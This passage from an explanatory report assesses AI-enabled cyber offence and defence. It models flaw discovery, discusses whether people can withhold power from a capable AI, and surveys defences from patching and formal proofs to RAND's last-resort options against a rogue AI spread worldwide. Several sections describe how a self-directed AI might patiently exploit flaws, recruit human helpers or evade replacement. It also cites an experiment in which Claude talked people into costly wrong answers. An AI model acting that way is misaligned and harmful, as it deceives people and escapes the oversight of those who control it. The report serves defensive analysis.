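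New flaws change the picture again. Suppose programmers add 20 a month, and each month both sides search all the software again, with a chance p of finding each remaining flaw. If r = 1 − p is the chance of missing a flaw in one search, and the defender fixes whatever it finds, the number open to attack eventually settles at:

20 × r ÷ (1 − r²)

The table gives the number of open flaws in each case, rounded to whole numbers.

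| | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender fixes everything it finds | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Defender fixes half of what it finds | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| Defender fixes half, and the attacker learns of all the flaws it finds | 14 | 50 | 54 |
| 20 new flaws a month, and the defender fixes everything it finds | 95 | 13 | 2 |

In the last row, better AI helps the defender from the start, because old flaws no longer pile up undiscovered. But AI also writes software. If it increased the number of new flaws from 20 a month to 200, about 20 would be open to attack even if both sides found 90%. That is more than when both sides find 50% and only 20 new flaws appear each month.

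If the two sides have unequal AI, the attacker can use 100 × a × (1 − d) of every 100 flaws, where a is the share the attacker finds and d is the share the defender finds and fixes. An attacker that finds 90% can use 81 flaws against a defender that finds 10%, but only one if the shares are reversed. A defender that finds and fixes 90% leaves only ten flaws open, even if the attacker finds all 100, so a country can become much safer without matching the best AI in the world. Similar AI on both sides would also help the defender, because both would tend to find the same flaws.

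The hardest case to rule out is a superintelligence that finds kinds of flaw the defender's AI would never recognise. If there were 20 such flaws, they would stay open however hard the defender searched. The model also counts flaws without measuring the damage each one allows. A single flaw in widely used software could allow more damage than 50 in obscure programs, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists needing only one success among attackers' advantages.

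### Can people withhold power from a capable AI?

An attacker with plenty of usable flaws still has to turn them into power. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes an AI's capability from its power to change the world. They expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations need time to adapt. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argued that even capable systems gain real-world power only through the choices of people and institutions. People can therefore limit an AI's access, monitor it and keep important decisions for themselves. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the main disagreement is that people who expect superintelligence tend to think greater capability leads almost inevitably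 to greater power.

The essay also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude was better than paid humans at talking people into costly wrong answers. That result weakens the prediction somewhat, but those humans had no special training.

One of several good replies to Narayanan and Kapoor is that many copies of an AI could try to break into thousands of organisations at once, so how much access it gets would depend on the least careful of them. Institutions that protect themselves well can't make the others do the same.

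A patient AI could also give up speed for greater intensity and control. Maschmeyer thinks such slow operations are mostly useless in a crisis and likely to be discovered too early. A self-directed AI might have no crisis to respond to, and could wait years for an employee to make a mistake. But its developer might replace it in the meantime, or a rival AI might fix the flaws it was relying on.

Human helpers could get an AI past barriers that hacking can't. Maschmeyer notes that a spy can blackmail somebody or force open a door, whereas a hacker cannot force a computer to break its own rules. He thinks cyber operations work best alongside this older kind of subversion. A Lawfare review of his later book goes further, saying cyber operations are often less effective than the older methods. An AI that could recruit people would therefore be more dangerous than one that could only hack, though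 its recruits could change sides or get caught, as spies do.

The pace of progress in 2026 poses a different problem for their argument. Institutions adopt new technology slowly because they need it to be reliable and approved. Criminals don't need reliability or approval, so they can use each improvement in AI as soon as it appears. Slow adoption may delay many of AI's effects on society, but in cyber conflict it could hold back defenders more than attackers.

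*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. A sceptic can accept that AI will automate much of AI research and still doubt that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Speed matters a great deal in cyber conflict because defenders could replace more old equipment in ten years than in one.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not substantially changed their view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restated it, and they planned to expand it into a book for 2027. In 2026 Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI was doing by pointing out that software companies where AI writes nearly all the code still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the hard-to-specify work between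 tasks. But he concedes that this could change if AI improved itself in a fully closed loop, and he thinks regulators should concentrate on that.

His argument therefore depends on people staying involved, and exploit_agent shows that attackers will remove people when it suits them. It is a narrow example, but it suggests that human control may not last where it slows down competitors or criminals.

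### What a cleverer attacker would still need

The limits most likely to weaken with greater intelligence are long preparation, careless mistakes and tools that are easy to detect. Intelligence alone can't give an AI access to an offline machine, though the AI may find a supplier or an employee who can reach it. Repair depends largely on the victim. If a power company keeps manual switches and staff who know how to use them, a smarter attacker gains little unless it can also damage the equipment. The company loses that protection if it replaces the switches with software.

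The effect of rival AI is harder to judge because it could help either attackers or defenders. If defenders search for flaws as effectively as attackers and patch them quickly, more capable AI on both sides should eventually make flaws scarce. If defenders patch slowly, it could leave them worse off for years.

Gartzke's objection is that temporary damage is useful only to an attacker who can exploit it, which would be true even for a perfect hacker. A state can send soldiers, but a self-directed AI would need people or machines to act for it before the victims recovered, and getting those may be harder than causing a blackout.

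## Which defences would hold against a more capable attacker?

Defences are most likely to hold if they don't depend on outthinking the attacker. A hand-operated switch, or a radio link that shares no parts with the telephone network, works much the same however clever the attacker is. Detection is less dependable because it pits the defender's skill against the attacker's. AI has found thousands of software flaws, but people write and install the fixes far more slowly. Defences against deception are weaker, and several reduce people's privacy or anonymity. Nobody has a reliable way to remove a runaway AI that has spread around the world.

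### Watching for intruders, or keeping them out

Detection systems look for signs of an intruder, such as a known malicious program or a login at an odd hour. Attackers try to look ordinary, and more capable ones will be better at it. A company whose system catches 95% of intruders in tests has learned little about how well it would detect an attacker unlike any in those tests.

If attacker and defender have equally capable AI, the defender might have the advantage, because it can watch the whole network and plant false passwords that only an intruder would try. Companies pay for this monitoring, but customers bear part of the loss from a break-in, so companies tend to spend too little on it.

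Physical separation forces the attacker to get a person or a device across the gap, as Stuxnet's makers did. A superintelligence might be very good at persuading that person, so separation is safer when two people must agree before anything crosses. Separation also costs money every day, because staff have to carry data by hand or visit equipment they could otherwise adjust from a desk.

### Thousands of flaws, hundreds of fixes

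In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had similar AI. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

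Open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, has been harder to fix. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, which had released fixes for 629 (12%) of those. Anthropic says human checking limits how many it can report. Some projects had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

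VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a failure and counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher count of 629 includes fixes by projects that never replied to the report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. But some of the criticism holds up. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but they had checked only about 17% of the total. Of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

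The security researcher Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for much of this. Anthropic reasonably withholds details of unpatched flaws because attackers could use them, but this makes the project hard to judge.

The shortage is mostly of people. According to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026), unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on software written in JavaScript, a language used on most websites. The team that handles vulnerability reports for many of those projects stopped work for almost three weeks in September and October so its members could rest. Companies fix their own code much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Companies that build products on free software could pay its maintainers, but each has an incentive to wait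 for another to do so.

### From a fix to an installed fix

Installing a patch often takes longer than writing it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 13,000 organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those already used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix a flaw completely had risen from 32 days to 43. These data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding.

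Glasswing's serious flaws took about two weeks each to patch. Adding the two delays gives a rough time from discovery to protection, though the figures come from different sets of flaws:

| | Writing the patch | Installing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent speeds | 14 days | 43 days | 57 days |
| AI writes the patch in a day | 1 day | 43 days | 44 days |
| Organisations install it in three days | 14 days | 3 days | 17 days |
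| Both | 1 day | 3 days | 4 days |

Installing patches faster therefore helps more than writing them faster, but it can't stop attacks that begin before a patch is released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2018 attackers began using a flaw 63 days after its patch on average, while by 2025 the estimated average was seven days before the patch. Keeping a flaw's details secret is also becoming less useful. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack while its discoverers are still keeping the details private.

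In June 2026, the US government responded by ordering its civilian agencies to fix some flaws within three days. According to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*, the deadline depends on whether the flaw is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use it, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. CyberScoop reports that agencies had 180 days to meet the deadlines. Private companies don't have to follow the order.

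Organisations have good reasons to install patches slowly. A hospital can't restart its machines during an operation, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack, as CrowdStrike's did. An attacker who took over an update system could reach every customer at once. Installing a patch on a few machines first reduces both risks but leaves the rest unpatched for longer. Defensive AI as capable as the attacker could shorten that delay by testing patches quickly. A far more capable attacker could still use flaws that the defender's AI had missed.

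### Software with a proof

Programmers can prove that certain kinds of flaw are absent instead of searching for them. They write an exact description of what the program should do, then a proof that the code does it, and a small separate program checks each step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for its 8,700 lines of code. Later, the US military research agency DARPA gave hackers access to one part of the computer system on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. The hackers had six weeks and could not reach the flight controls from there.

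Even a more intelligent attacker can't make a valid proof false, so software proven to match its description should hold up unusually well. The attacker would have to exploit something outside the proof, such as a mistake in the description or a fault in the processor. A stolen password would also work, because the program would be behaving as described when it let the attacker in.

The drawback is cost. The seL4 proof and the tools for it took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, an operating system of 30 million lines would need:

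30,000,000 ÷ 8,700 × 20 ≈ 69,000 person-years

The true figure would probably be higher, because larger programs have more interacting parts. AI could change this more than it does most defences. The checking program would reject a bad proof whoever wrote it, so defenders could have an AI they didn't fully trust write the proofs. They would still have to decide what the software ought to do. For now, engineers can verify the small parts that keep the rest of the software separated, as on the helicopter. Software makers would have to pay for the work, but they are seldom liable for flaws, so they have little reason to rewrite programs that already sell.

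### Fallbacks that still work

When the networks at Facebook and Rogers failed, engineers needed those same networks to repair them. A separate management network, with its own equipment and connections, avoids this problem. But it can reach every important machine, which makes it an attractive target, as the attacks on KA-SAT and Kyivstar showed. It would be safer if no single command could change more than a small part of the system, and if engineers could disconnect the management network and work on site.

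Separating networks is expensive for large operators. After Rogers's 2022 outage, its chief executive told Canadian legislators that splitting the company's mobile network from its home internet network would cost at least C$250 million. Operators find it hard to charge for separation because customers would benefit from it every day but notice it only in a crisis.

The fallback also has to be independent of the system it replaces. Roaming on a competitor's network usually requires the customer's own operator to confirm the customer's identity, so it fails if the attack has wiped that operator's customer database. A radio link between two emergency centres does not need that database, but it carries far fewer messages and a nearby attacker could jam it.

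Some countries are removing fallbacks to save money. Britain plans to finish switching off its analogue telephone network in January 2027. Many of the old telephones drew power from the exchange, so they worked during a local blackout, but the replacements need mains electricity or a battery in the home. The ability to use manual controls can be lost less noticeably, when the last employees who have used them retire.

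Large electrical transformers can take two years or more to replace, so a grid company needs spares before an attack. Regulators can require spares and regular drills, which customers would then pay for through their bills. A far more capable attacker could still damage more machines than there are spares, or send repair crews to the wrong place with false orders. An AI as capable as the attacker would help the company direct repairs, but the company would still need spare transformers.

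### Changing the codes

The defence against a weakness in shared cryptography is to switch to different algorithms. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024 and has proposed removing the older algorithms from its standards by 2035. The change is slow because encryption is built into billions of devices, some of which can't receive updates. The old algorithms also seem to work perfectly until someone breaks them, so owners are tempted to wait.

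Nobody has proved that the new algorithms are unbreakable, and a superintelligence might find a weakness in them too. Defenders can prepare by making algorithms quick to replace and by using ones that rest on different mathematical problems. Equally capable AI could search an algorithm for weaknesses before it is widely adopted, and help engineers find every place that still uses an old one.

Governments can protect a few vital links with a one-time pad. Both ends hold the same list of random numbers and use each number once to scramble the message. If the list stays secret, an attacker cannot recover the text, however intelligent it is. The hotline between Washington and Moscow used this method from 1963, with lists that each side delivered by hand. The method is impractical for a whole country's internet traffic, and it does not stop an attacker from cutting the line.

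### Who is really speaking?

A government can add a digital signature to its messages, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any phone can check. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado showed that phones accepted fake presidential alerts without any proof of origin. They estimated that four small transmitters could reach about 90% of the phones in a 50,000-seat stadium. To sign alerts, governments, phone makers and network operators would all have to agree on a standard and have the system in place before a crisis.

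People can use the same idea without technology. A garrison commander and headquarters, or the members of a family, could agree on a code phrase in person.

Cameras and editing programs can attach a provenance record to a picture or video, which is a signed history of where the file came from and how it was changed. In a 2023 experiment with 595 people in Britain and the United States, these records made people trust deceptive images less, but incomplete records also made them trust honest images less. Social media companies often remove or hide the records. In 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a provenance record to eight platforms, and only one told viewers that it wasn't real. Camera makers and social media companies bear the cost of the records, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

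### Real people and coordinated accounts

Proof of personhood means showing that a person is behind an account, for example with an identity document or an eye scan. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity signals among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive. But they warn that millions of people have no documents and that dissidents need anonymity to speak safely. They suggest systems that confirm someone is human without revealing who they are, along with repeated checks and small fees.

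Even modest barriers make fake accounts more expensive to create in bulk. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found in 2025 that passing the text-message check on a new account cost an average of $0.26 with an American number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. A million accounts would therefore cost $260,000 or $4.9 million, which could discourage a small criminal group but hardly a state. South Korea went further from 2007 and made users of large websites prove their identity, but an official study found that the share of abusive comments fell by only about one percentage point. Hackers later stole the details of up to 35 million users of one company, and the country's constitutional court struck the law down in 2012.

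Another approach is to look for accounts that act together. Schroeder and colleagues want social media companies to scan continuously for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence, with outside auditors checking the results. This avoids having to judge whether a post is true. They also propose:

- labels on suspicious posts, which users could choose to hide
- simulated swarms, to test the detectors against tactics that attackers haven't used yet
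- an international network of researchers to share evidence
- pressure through advertisers and app stores on companies that refuse to act

The paper reports no tests of how well this package would work, and it predicts that attackers will copy the patterns of real protest movements. A swarm could also misuse the labels by reporting its opponents as fake. Companies would have to pay for the scanning and could lose advertising, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that attract it. Politicians who could force the companies to act sometimes benefit from manipulation themselves.

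### Warning people beforehand

Advance warnings, often called prebunking, show people a manipulative technique before they encounter it. In a 2022 study, people who had watched a short prebunking video as a YouTube advertisement were about 5% better at recognising the technique when tested within a day. Other experiments have found that the effect fades unless people get reminders. A 2023 reanalysis of prebunking games found that they mostly made players more likely to call any story false, including true ones. This would help an attacker who wanted to spread distrust.

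Specific warnings may work better than general ones. Ukraine warned people to expect a fake surrender video, and the video failed, though nobody knows how much the warning contributed. Governments and social media companies would have to keep paying for campaigns whose results are hard to see.

| Measure | Cost to privacy or anonymity | If the attacker is far more capable | If defenders have equal AI |
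|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | Very low | It could steal the key or use channels where nobody checks | Better protection of the key, but otherwise little change |
| Provenance records | Can reveal who filmed something and where | It could film a staged event with a real camera | AI assistants could check records for their users |
| Proof of personhood | High unless the system hides identities | It could rent or hijack real people's accounts | Easier to spot hijacked accounts than rented ones |
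| Detecting coordinated accounts | Companies must monitor everyone's behaviour | It could make each account look independent | A closer contest, in which companies have more data |
| Advance warnings | None | It could use new tricks or mislead with true facts | Faster and more specific warnings |

Signed messages seem the best value here, because they are cheap and don't threaten anyone's anonymity. But a signature shows only that a message is official, so it doesn't protect people from a persuasive AI that is open about being an AI.

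### If the AI has already spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three last-resort options that the United States could use quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. It finds none of them reliable.

The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take:

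150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Even then, a windowless building with metal walls might cut the pulse to a tenth of its strength, so some data centres could survive while power grids failed. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet would deprive the AI of a way to spread and coordinate its copies. The US government's best chance would be to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. Most name lookups would fail about a day after those servers shut down, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disrupting the routes that data take would require control of many foreign companies, and the AI might find other routes.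 Physically disconnecting the internet would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private cables and satellites would remain.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt payments, public safety and the control of power and water systems, and it would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet. The harm would be much smaller in a country that already had manual controls and independent radio links, so ordinary preparations for a blackout could make a shutdown more practical.

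Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the runaway one. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needed, while others would find and delete its copies. These programs could run on whole data centres, while the runaway AI might have to run on stolen machines. They seem more promising than the other options and would do less damage, but they don't yet exist. Restricting them tightly enough to keep them under control might leave them too weak to win, but without such restrictions they could become a second runaway AI.

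The study left out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, which might work well if someone noticed the problem early. Vermeer recommends that governments agree on plans before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes preventive rules. Outside testers would check powerful models for dangerous cyber abilities and for loss of control, and the government could block a release. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

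Such rules restrain only developers within a government's reach. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if defences around the targets worked, they would also protect against a hostile state's obedient AI or a model that anyone can download. But thousands of power companies, telephone operators and hospitals would have to put those defences in place, and many of them still take six weeks to install a patch.
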